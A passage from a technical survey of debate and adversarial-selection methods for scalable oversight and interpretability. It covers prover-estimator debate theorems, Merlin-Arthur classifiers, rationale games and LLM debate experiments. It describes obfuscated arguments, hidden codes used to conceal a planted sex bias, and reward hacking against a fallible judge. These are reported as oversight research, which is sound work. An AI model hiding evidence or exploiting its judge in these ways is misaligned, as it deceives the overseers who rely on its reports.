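With a million subclaims instead of ten, Bob could give each one a probability of 0.999999, and the honest Alice would gain only a millionth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number ρ. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its subclaims has at most an ε chance of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

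If the conclusion requires all ten subclaims, making one wrong at random gives each a 10% chance of error and makes the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 10. If it requires only two of three subclaims to be true, one error doesn't affect it. Making two wrong at random gives each a 2/3 chance of error, so ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

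Stability limits how well Bob can hide an error. If his probabilities for the subclaims give the conclusion a chance δ of being wrong, at least one of those probabilities must be off by at least δ/ρ, and Alice can pursue that subclaim. To compensate for the smaller error, the protocol multiplies the reward's weight by ρ each round, until the weight reaches 1 in the last. The honest Alice may lose a little in early rounds, for instance if Bob's new probabilities are even further from the truth than his previous one. But the next round counts for more, and Bob can't influence the result of the last round.

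Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an argument with d levels below the original question.

Completeness means that if Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

**Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who limits her average reward to

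(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that more computing power can reduce. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

The soundness proof constructs a Bob who queries Alice's own strategy many times and corrects his probabilities until she can no longer tell them from the truth. He can use any knowledge that would let her exploit his estimates. Trainers can also tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, because she can't match an honest prover's average without answering nearly all questions correctly.

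The 2025 version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others. Three further authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it with the definition above, which uses each subclaim's overall probability.

### What the guarantees cost

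To guard against false conclusions, the protocol also rejects some true ones. Alice loses if the only efficient arguments for a correct answer are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements.

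Debate is poorly suited to a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary. The margin η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), and the computation Bob needs grows with 1/η². With three subclaims per step and six levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average of 1/17 if any two of the three subclaims are enough, but only 1/2,187 if all three are necessary. By this bound, Bob needs about 16,000 times as much computation when all three are necessary.

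Whether debate takes less computation than checking everything also depends on stability. With q subclaims per step, the full argument has about q^d endpoints, while Bob's computation grows roughly as ρ^(2d). For deep arguments, the proven bound is therefore lower than the computation for a full check only if ρ² is less than q. The two-out-of-three rule meets this condition, because 1.5² is 2.25, which is less than 3, but the three-out-of-three rule does not.

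Adding more subclaims per step sharply raises the upper bound on Bob's size. He must assign a probability to every combination of subclaims, and the bound includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and ten billion for ten. A trained estimator might be much smaller than the bound allows, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the protocol is computationally practical.

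Both guarantees also concern averages. Soundness is averaged over the questions used in training, so Alice could still get a rare kind of question wrong with little effect on her reward.

Explanations of networks may often be unstable when large contributions cancel. In the earlier sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, the total is 1 if 5,050 terms are positive. If Alice argues from all the signs at once that the total is positive, errors in just 50 of the positive terms would overturn her conclusion, so ρ is about 101, compared with 4 for the drug studies. She might find a more stable argument, perhaps one based on random samples of the terms, but we would learn little from it about individual components.

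Prover-estimator debate also gives less information about where an argument fails. In the sum of eight numbers, the judge at least saw the false entry. Here Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue because she thinks Bob's probability for it is wrong, not because it is important. If the argument is obfuscated, Bob can win while the debate ends at a true subclaim. A researcher then learns that the explanation is unreliable, but not which component it left out.

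### Whether real debates can meet the conditions

Irving has stressed in an online comment that Alice must know the answers to her subclaims as well as have a stable argument. A problem can be mathematically re-encoded so that it always offers plenty of independent evidence, which would make the argument stable. Without the requirement on Alice's knowledge, this re-encoding would satisfy the theorem even for problems where it would be useless in practice because she couldn't answer the re-encoded claims.

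Irving and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, discussed oversight methods of this kind for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim was about the difficulty of the whole problem and did not contradict any of the theorems. But the theorems don't refute it either, since they assume that the final human judgement is correct and that the debaters learn to play well.

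Human debaters produced obfuscated arguments in Barnes and Christiano's trials, but it is less clear how often trained models would. Irving thinks the experiments since 2018, on debate and on other oversight methods, have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He wants more trials with human participants and datasets designed to provoke such arguments.

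## Games that select pixels, words and graph paths

The experiments closest to adversarial argument selection work on a network's input, not on its attention heads or connections. Two players choose pixels, words or other features, and a classifier makes a prediction from their choices. Most of these games train the classifier together with the players, which produces a new network whose evidence is visible. Only a few are designed to explain an existing network.

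### Revealing pixels to a fixed judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained an image classifier to name a digit from only 4 or 6 of its non-black pixels, picked at random, then used it as a fixed judge. Both players see the whole image, but the judge receives only the pixels they reveal. One player argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They state their digits, then take turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge has all 4 or 6. The player whose digit the judge scores higher wins, regardless of the scores of the other eight digits.

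In a second version, the liar doesn't name a digit in advance and wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the uncommitted version is more comparable to the test on random pixels, because the judge has to choose among ten digits in both. The gain over random pixels in that version is 15 points with 6 pixels and about 12 with 4.

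Commitment makes such a difference because an uncommitted liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels suit. A liar who has committed to a 7 must defend it, and the honest player can pick pixels that don't fit a 7. The honest player benefited from commitment even though Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

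The order of play also mattered. With 4 pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first, which is barely better than random pixels. The player who moves second also moves last, and can always ignore the previous pixel and play as if going first.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, for example, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the honest player could not reveal one. An explanation game has the same weakness if its list of components leaves out the kind of evidence that one side needs.

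Irving and colleagues chose each move with a tree search that tried 10,000 continuations and scored them with the judge itself, rather than training the players. The results therefore describe strong play by two sides with full access to the judge, and they provide no evidence about whether two learning policies would play as well. The experiment also recorded only who won, so it did not measure whether the revealed pixels were the ones that mattered most to the judge.

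### Selectors that pass the answer in code

A classifier trained together with a selector can come to rely on patterns in what the selector picks. For example, a selector might pick a few words from a product review, and a classifier might have to decide from those words alone whether the review is positive. If both are rewarded for correct answers, training can produce a code in which the selector picks a comma from every negative review and a full stop from every positive one. The classifier is then always right, but the selected punctuation is useless to a reader as evidence.

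*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds an opponent that can copy the code. For the class "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews, while an opposing selector picks words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives only the chosen words and estimates the probability that they came from a positive review. Both selectors are trained to raise that probability, and the discriminator is trained to tell the two sources apart. The selections must be short and mostly unbroken stretches of text. A matching game, with the labels swapped, runs for the class "negative".

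Suppose commas appear in 95% of both positive and negative reviews, but "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the first selector picks commas, its opponent can pick them just as often, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and the first selector no longer gains by picking them. If the first selector picks "excellent", its opponent can do the same in only 5% of negative reviews. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, there is then an 86% chance (0.30 out of 0.35) that an "excellent" came from a positive review.

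Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The opponent's best reply is to select each word with a frequency of

min(its frequency in the first selector's choices, its frequency in negative reviews),

so the first selector does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews. The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, and that the selectors pick each word independently. Ordinary text breaks the assumption all the time, for instance whenever "not" comes before "good".

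After training, the selectors for both classes run on every review, so a reader gets the best evidence for a positive verdict and for a negative one. For one beer with a good appearance rating, the positive selection was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the negative one was "really light body like water". The negative phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth rather than how it looks.

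Unlike the players in adversarial argument selection, these two selectors never respond to each other's selections. During training they select from different reviews, and no estimate uses both selections together.

### Merlin, Morgana and a hidden feature

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an opponent against the same kind of code, but the opponent works on the same input as the first selector. A classifier called Arthur receives a small part of an input from one of two selectors, Merlin or Morgana, without being told which. Merlin picks features to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana picks features to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur may also answer "Don't know!", which counts as a success when the features came from Morgana.

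They illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could adopt a code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Morgana defeats it by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is to give no answer when shown sea or sky, so Merlin can succeed only by showing the boat or the island itself.

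Arthur's training loss is a weighted average,

(1 − γ) × (loss on Merlin's features) + γ × (loss on Morgana's features),

so setting γ to 0 removes Morgana's influence. Wäldchen and colleagues used this to test whether a biased system could hide its bias. They took census records with 12 features per person, trained the system to accept men and reject women, and let Merlin show only one feature. A penalty β discouraged Merlin from showing the feature "sex".

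| Weight on Morgana (γ) | Penalty for showing sex (β) | What Merlin showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Open discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Hidden discrimination |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Open discrimination |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other features | Accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

In the second row, the system still sorted people by sex, but the evidence it showed was only their education or working hours. The values of these features hardly mattered, because the choice of which one to show signalled the person's sex. Morgana could break this code by showing a man's working hours or a woman's education. Once Arthur had to withstand this attack, the system could only discriminate openly or stop discriminating.

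Wäldchen and colleagues had first removed two features, marital status and relationship, that are strongly correlated with sex. With those included, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur a person's sex. An opponent like Morgana can expose arbitrary codes, but she can't stop Merlin from using these features, because their correlation with sex exists in the data.

### A bound on how informative the features are

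The Merlin-Arthur game also comes with a theorem about the precision of the features Merlin selects. Merlin selects a feature from each image, and some share of all the images containing that feature belong to the same class as the original image. Merlin's precision is the average of this share over all images. With two equally common classes, a precision of 1 means that the features determine the class, while uninformative features would give a precision of 0.5.

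Measuring precision directly is usually impossible, because a given set of pixel values may never occur twice. Wäldchen and colleagues bound it using two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. One, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's features. The other, ε_s, is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give a wrong class. Both refer to whichever class has the higher rate. Then

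precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B),

where B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. A further inequality turns precision into mutual information, the number of bits that the features reveal about the class.

The number α measures how often Morgana succeeds on inputs that contain one of Merlin's persuasive features, relative to Merlin's success rate. A small α loosens the bound, because a low ε_s proves little if Morgana is a weak searcher.

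The number κ, which Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation, accounts for an unusual kind of dataset, in which features spread over many images in one class are concentrated in a few images of the other. Their example has two classes of seven images each. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In the second, six images each show one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows Arthur a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for six images out of seven. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the seventh. Both error rates are therefore 1/7, yet each fish appears in exactly one image of each class and so carries no information about the class. Here κ is 6, because the six fish appear in separate images in the first class but share one image in the second. This gives a lower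 bound on precision of 0.36, below the true value of 0.5.

How much the guarantee is worth depends heavily on the ratio κ/α. These are the results for two equally common classes when both error rates are 5%:

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information (out of 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 16 | 0.49 | None |

The bound is therefore useful only if κ is fairly small and Morgana is roughly as capable as Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues assume both. They can prove that κ is no larger than the number of possible features in an input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image. They conjecture that even when a dataset contains a feature set with a large κ, identifying that set would be computationally hard for Merlin. When there are few enough features, an exhaustive search can replace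 Morgana, so α is no longer a concern. For example, a record with 14 features has only 3,432 subsets of size seven.

They checked the bound on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, where small groups of pixels recur and precision can be measured. One feature that Merlin picked from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound was always below the measured precision, which supports the assumption for these digits. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels but far too low when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two classes.

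Even a tight bound guarantees only that the chosen features are informative. If an image has ten equally good clues and Merlin may show three, the explanation omits the other seven. Merlin also never gains by showing evidence against the correct class, and Arthur judges Merlin's selection without seeing Morgana's. The explanation would omit a pair of components that cancel, like B and C in the three-component network.

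### From pixels to concepts

The pixel game works much worse on larger and more varied images. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. A separate pretrained network first converts the image into scores for a fixed list of concepts. For photographs, the concepts are words and phrases from image captions, and each selector passes 32 of them to Arthur. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple geometric objects, the concepts describe the objects, and each selector passes 12.

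The table gives the share of test images that each system classified correctly. In the two games, Arthur used only Merlin's selection. The last column gives the result for a comparable classifier that uses concept scores without selectors.

| Dataset | Pixel game | Concept game | Concepts, no game |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
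| COCOLogic (photographs, logical rules) | 42.6% | 75.4% | 70.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.8% |

The results on photographs improved partly because selecting 32 items from a list of concepts is easier than selecting a region from 50,000 pixels. They also improved partly because the concept scores come from CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions, while the pixel game started from a smaller pretrained classifier.

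Morgana rarely fooled Arthur in either game. In the pixel game on CIFAR-100, Arthur withstood Morgana on 96.3% of images but could name the right class from Merlin's pixels on only 15.3%. An Arthur that always answered "Don't know!" would withstand Morgana every time, so resistance to Morgana is meaningful only alongside accuracy on Merlin's features, and the theorem requires both.

Turan and colleagues also acknowledge that κ and α "cannot in general be estimated from data". For scores like CLIP's, they can't measure precision directly either, because exact values hardly ever recur. They use the theorem to motivate the design and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

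They also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, an irrelevant property such as the colour grey is associated with a class in the training images but not in the test images. When every CLEVR-Hans3 training image contained the shortcut, the concept game reached 94.2% on the test images, compared with 95.0% for the classifier without a game. When 1% of the training images were free of the shortcut, the game reached 97.1% and the other classifier 94.8%. This makes sense if Morgana needs counterexamples. If grey cubes appear in only one class in the training data, they are valid evidence for that class there, and Morgana can't use them to suggest the wrong class until some images break the rule. But on CLEVR-Hans7, the game was ahead even with no clean images, by 92.2% to 90.7%.

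### Taking turns over a graph or a finished classifier

In the games with Merlin and Morgana, the classifier receives each side's selection separately. In other systems, as in adversarial argument selection, two players contribute to one exchange.

*Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt et al., 2020) applies debate to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a person, the relation "works for" and a company. One player looks for paths through the graph that support a proposed link, and the other looks for paths that count against it. For the claim that someone is Canadian, a supporting path might lead from the person to a school and from the school to Toronto, while an opposing path might lead through a place on Finland's national team. A classifier judges from the paths whether the claim is true. Unlike the MNIST players, these players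 are trained, using reinforcement learning. The method did better than several standard methods on benchmark graphs, and people in a survey found the paths informative. But the players argue about whether a fact is true, not about why an existing network gives a particular answer.

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, aim to explain an existing network. They first convert the internal activity of a trained image classifier into a limited set of discrete features, then train a substitute classifier to reproduce the original's answers from those features. One player argues for the original's answer, say "cat", and the other argues against it. The players take turns naming a feature, and each can see every feature named so far. Of the games in this section, this is the most similar to adversarial argument selection.

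The scoring is different, however. After each pair of moves, the substitute classifier runs on just those two features, with everything else masked, and the game compares its confidence in "cat" with its confidence when it has all the features:

Δ = |confidence with all features − confidence with the two features|.

If Δ is below a threshold, the supporter gains a point and the opponent loses one. Otherwise the opponent gains the point. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 gives the supporter a point, and a drop from 0.95 to 0.60 gives the opponent a point. At the end, each player also states a class. If only one player's class matches the substitute's answer on all the features they have named, that player gains another point.

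An opponent can therefore score without finding anything important, because any irrelevant reply leaves Δ large if no single feature is enough to restore the classifier's confidence. The game also scores each pair separately, so a feature that matters only in combination with features from earlier turns earns credit only through the single point at the end. Training includes a separate reward for choosing features unlike the other player's, so a difference between the two lists may come from that reward rather than from the contest.

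Kori and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often the outcome of the debate agreed with the original classifier. On MNIST, across three classifiers and two ways of forming the features, agreement was 38% to 53% for debates of length 4 and 78% to 86% for length 10. Short debates often failed to capture the reasons for an answer, even though the classifiers were right at least 98% of the time. On a dataset of simple geometric shapes, the highest agreement for length 10 was 99%.

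### Players with features of their own

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) is the successor to visual debates and gives each class its own player with its own set of features. The player for the classifier's top class debates the player for its second choice. The two players take turns adding one feature and make the same number of moves. Each player has a private classifier that estimates the top class's probability from all the features so far. If a player's estimate goes up after the other's move, it counts that feature as support, even if the other player played it as an attack. The exchange ends when the two players agree or when new features add little to the earlier ones.

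The method was tested on photographs of animals and human faces, using two standard image classifiers. Some versions of the classifiers were trained normally, some were trained on data with 10% of the labels switched, and some had random weights and no training. The method was compared with GradCAM, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LIME, four widely used methods that assign importance to parts of an image without any players.

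Completeness, one measure of faithfulness, is how often the substitute classifier reproduces the original classifier's answer from the features in the exchange. After normal training, completeness for the classifier with more layers was 96% on faces and 99% on animals, compared with 74% and 70% for the best of the four other methods.

Another of their results casts doubt on how closely the substitute matches the original classifier. The classifier trained on faces with some labels switched was right on 61% of test images. The substitute, which used the discrete features, was right on 91%, so the two disagreed on at least 30% of the images. For animals, the figures were 47% and 71%, so they disagreed on at least 24%. Kori and colleagues call the substitute's accuracy against the true labels "correctness" and count a high score in the method's favour. But an explanation of a faulty classifier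 should reproduce its mistakes, and a substitute that avoids them must work differently.

Again for the deeper classifier after normal training, the players agreed by the end in only 24% of exchanges about animals and 42% of those about faces. With switched labels, agreement rose to 44% and 54%. Kori and colleagues had expected this increase because wrong labels mix up the features of different classes, and a player is easier to persuade with features that resemble its own. The paper includes no user study and does not test whether the exchanges help people understand or predict a classifier.

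### Do people recognise the evidence?

Chang and colleagues did involve people, and compared their game with two systems that have no opponent. One is RNP, the cooperative system described earlier, in which one selector and one classifier are trained together. The other takes a classifier already trained on whole reviews and trains one selector per class to find words that raise that class's score. All three use the same kinds of network and select about the same amount of text, roughly 20% of an Amazon review and 10% of a beer or hotel review.

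The table shows the percentage of selected words that also appear in a reference selection. People marked the reference words in the beer reviews, and the Amazon reference words came from rules that separated each review's pros from its cons.

| Reviews | RNP | Selector for a finished classifier | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, books | 55.1 | 64.5 | 68.7 |
| Amazon, electronics | 49.7 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
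| Beer, appearance | 72.0 | 64.2 | 76.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 70.5 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| Beer, palate | 53.1 | 33.0 | 56.6 |

The game also did best on all three aspects of the hotel reviews. Its one clear failure was on aroma, where the marked passages often mix praise and criticism. A selector that looks for only praise or only criticism will miss the other.

Chang and colleagues then showed selections to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using 100 reviews per task. The workers guessed each review's sentiment and, for beer and hotels, which aspect it was about. A selection meant to mislead, by supporting the wrong label, counted as a success if the worker guessed wrong. The game did better in nearly every case. The exceptions were aroma, again, and misleading selections about hotel cleanliness, which led workers to the wrong sentiment 69% of the time but often used words about another aspect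 of the hotel.

These results concern what people accept as evidence. They don't establish that a classifier given the whole review would rely on the selected words.

### Comparisons with a single selector

Training the same system with and without an opponent is the clearest way to measure what the opponent adds. The census experiment did this by changing γ. With the penalty at 3.5 in both cases, Merlin hid the feature that determined the decision when Morgana had no influence and revealed it when Morgana did. This is direct evidence that an opponent can improve a selection, although it involves one feature out of 12 and a bias that the researchers introduced themselves.

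The text experiments also suggest that the opponent helps, but less clearly. RNP makes one selection for the whole review, which may mix pros and cons, while the game selects evidence for one class at a time. The selectors trained for a finished classifier, without an opponent, also select evidence one class at a time, and on Amazon reviews they achieved about 70% of the game's improvement over RNP. On beer reviews they did worse than RNP, so the game's advantage on appearance and palate must come from either the opponent or training the classifier together with the selectors.

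The main comparison for the concept game is with a classifier trained without Merlin or Morgana. On photographs, the game and this classifier also used different versions of the concept scores. On CLEVR-Hans they used the same scores, and the game was ahead by 0.8 points on one dataset and 0.1 on the other. Arthur had only 12 concepts while the other classifier had all of them, so even a tie would mean that Merlin had found most of what was needed. The comparison doesn't show whether Merlin needed Morgana to do this, because the other classifier lacks both of them.

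The MNIST game has only random pixels as a baseline. An honest player using the same search without an opponent would probably have convinced the judge more than 88.9% of the time, but a liar playing alone probably would have too. The opponent helped by making the judge's verdict depend on the truth, not by choosing better pixels.

Kori, Rago and Toni compared their exchanges with methods that have no players, but did not test a version in which the top class's player chose all the features. That player might have matched the classifier's answers just as often. If so, the opponent's features would add information about the runner-up class without making the explanation more faithful.

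## Whether two learning policies settle, and on what

A single selector is trained to minimize one loss. A small enough gradient step lowers that loss, and a falling loss shows that training is working. Two selectors trained against each other have no such measure of progress. A win rate that stays at 50% can mean that both are improving at the same pace, that neither is learning, or that they are cycling through the same strategies.

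Stable training, an accurate verdict and the discovery of the important evidence are separate outcomes. Most experiments with language models have measured the accuracy of verdicts. Fewer have measured stability, and hardly any have checked whether the debaters found the important evidence.

### A game that spirals outward

In a simple game, the maximiser chooses a number x, the minimiser chooses a number y, and the payoff is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

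Suppose both players learn by taking gradient steps of size η at the same time. The payoff changes at rate y as x increases and at rate x as y increases, so

new x = x + ηy and new y = y − ηx.

If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, they circle it about once every 63 steps and end each circle 37% further away. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. Gradient descent on the single loss x² + y², with the same step size, would bring them to less than a millionth of their starting distance from equilibrium in 63 steps.

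A smaller step only slows the spiral. With η = 0.01, each lap still increases the players' distance from the centre by about 3%. If the players update in turn, so that the minimiser responds to the maximiser's new x, they stop spiralling outward but keep circling at roughly the same distance.

A penalty for moving too far from an anchor can make the players converge to the equilibrium. Suppose each player's penalty is c/2 times its squared distance from an anchor at 0. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the players then get closer to the equilibrium at every step. People who train language models often add a similar penalty for moving away from the starting model. But if the anchor isn't at the equilibrium, the players settle somewhere else. With anchors at x = 1 and y = 0 and with c = 1, they settle at x = 0.5 and y = −0.5.

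Choosing components can produce the same game. Let A and D each add 4 to an estimate. S subtracts 4 only while D is active, and E subtracts 4 only while A is active. Each player lists one component without seeing the other's choice. The maximiser lists A with probability ½ + x and D otherwise, while the minimiser lists S with probability ½ + y and E otherwise. The average estimate is

2 + 8xy.

If the minimiser favours S, the maximiser learns to list A. The minimiser then switches to E, the maximiser switches to D, and the minimiser goes back to S. Stopping training during the cycle would produce a maximiser that nearly always lists A or one that nearly always lists D, although the two components matter equally.

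In adversarial argument selection, the minimiser sees the maximiser's choice first, so it can learn a separate reply to each choice. Games in which every earlier move is visible always have optimal strategies without randomness, which removes one reason for the policies to circle. But until the minimiser learns to distinguish the maximiser's choices, it is in much the same position as if it couldn't see them.

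Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are the best-known case of this problem in machine learning. A generator produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In the smallest version, all the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs x, and the discriminator gives a point s the score ys. The generator adjusts x to raise its output's score, xy. The discriminator adjusts y to lower xy, because real data always score 0 and it is trained to score them above fake data. These opposing updates make x and y oscillate, and larger GANs tend to oscillate too. Their generators can also collapse, producing only a few outputs that fool the current discriminator, then switching to others once the discriminator learns to reject those. The Merlin-Arthur classifiers and the word selectors in the last section also train opposing networks together, so they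 face the same risk.

### What average play guarantees

When the players of xy update in turn, x and y never settle, but their averages over time do. With η = 0.1, each change in x is 0.1 times the current y, so the y values sum to ten times the overall change in x. If the players start at a distance of 1 from equilibrium, x can't change by more than about 2 overall, so after 1,000 turns the average y is within about 0.02 of its equilibrium value.

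No-regret learning generalises this. A player's external regret is the total it would have earned with the best fixed choice minus the total it did earn. Suppose two players in a zero-sum game each keep their average regret per game below ε, and the maximiser's average payoff is v. Then the maximiser could not have averaged more than v + ε with any fixed choice against the minimiser's average strategy, and no fixed choice by the minimiser would have held the maximiser's average strategy below v − ε. So neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy, and the average strategies approach equilibrium as ε shrinks.

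The guarantee applies to the average strategy, not the final one. Averaging a network's weights over training does not average its behaviour, so to use this result, one would have to keep many earlier versions of each policy and pick one at random for every game. In the example with A and D, one could run versions from the whole cycle and combine the components they select.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how to keep regret low when there are too many possible moves to list. It treats each possible text as one move. Lists of components raise the same difficulty, because there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 26 out of 156.

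Older methods need computation that grows as a power of N, the number of possible moves. An oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far would avoid this. But earlier work showed that an efficient player with such an oracle still can't, in general, keep its regret below the order of √N. One weakness of such a player is its predictability. If the minimiser has listed S slightly more often than E, the maximiser is certain to list A, and a minimiser that knows this will list E.

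Adding random noise to the record before the oracle chooses makes its choice between nearly tied options unpredictable. With this noise, regret over T games grows only as √(T ln N). For the lists of 26 components, ln N is about 68. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constant factors, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes about 27,000 games.

That result for external regret was already known. Chen and colleagues prove that one algorithm can keep both external and internal regret equally low. Internal regret is the most a player could have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. Low external regret is enough for a zero-sum debate, but internal regret matters when the players' interests partly overlap.

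The proof counts each call to the oracle as a single step, although finding the best reply among all possible texts is most of the difficulty. A language model only approximates such an oracle, and ordinary gradient training of a large network is not guaranteed to achieve low regret.

Their experiment tests whether noise helps the judge choose correct answers. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about long passages that only the debaters could read. The researchers added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three versions than in a version without noise. Only the combination reached statistical significance, at p = 0.045 in a one-sided test, which is weak evidence given that three versions were tested. No model's weights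 changed, so the experiment can't show whether learning policies cycle or settle.

Even a proven equilibrium would depend on how the game is scored. If a fallible judge finds some falsehoods persuasive, the players may settle on those, and the estimate in adversarial argument selection can drift from the truth even if both players play perfectly.

### Debaters trained to quote a hidden story

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first clear sign that training debaters could help a judge. The debates used hard questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the text, but the judge saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted.

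The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model for its time, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. Each debater spoke twice, without seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. During training, the debater model was not told which answer was correct. It produced two alternative speeches at each turn, and the judge's final confidence determined which one it should prefer.

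Debate training raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The comparison was consultancy, in which a model argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other. These are averages over all stages of training:

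| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from reading the cases for both answers together. Refutation appeared to add little, and judges were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and had no chance to reply.

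Having an opponent seemed to change what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. What the debaters learned also worked on another judge. Their win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, apparently because they had learned tricks that suited one particular judge.

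The experiment provides little evidence about long-run stability. It had two rounds of training, and both rounds started from the same initial model and used a fixed collection of debates, so the two sides had little opportunity to keep adapting to each other without settling.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

If a judge's verdict is the only reward, a model can get more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes than by solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and is a serious risk when the judge is weaker than the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained critic can prevent it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.

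One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both of their debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob writes a short critique of her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides eight times whether her final answer is correct. If it accepts the answer six times, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The judge never changes during training. The researchers had an answer key, but in the debates they used it only to measure the results.

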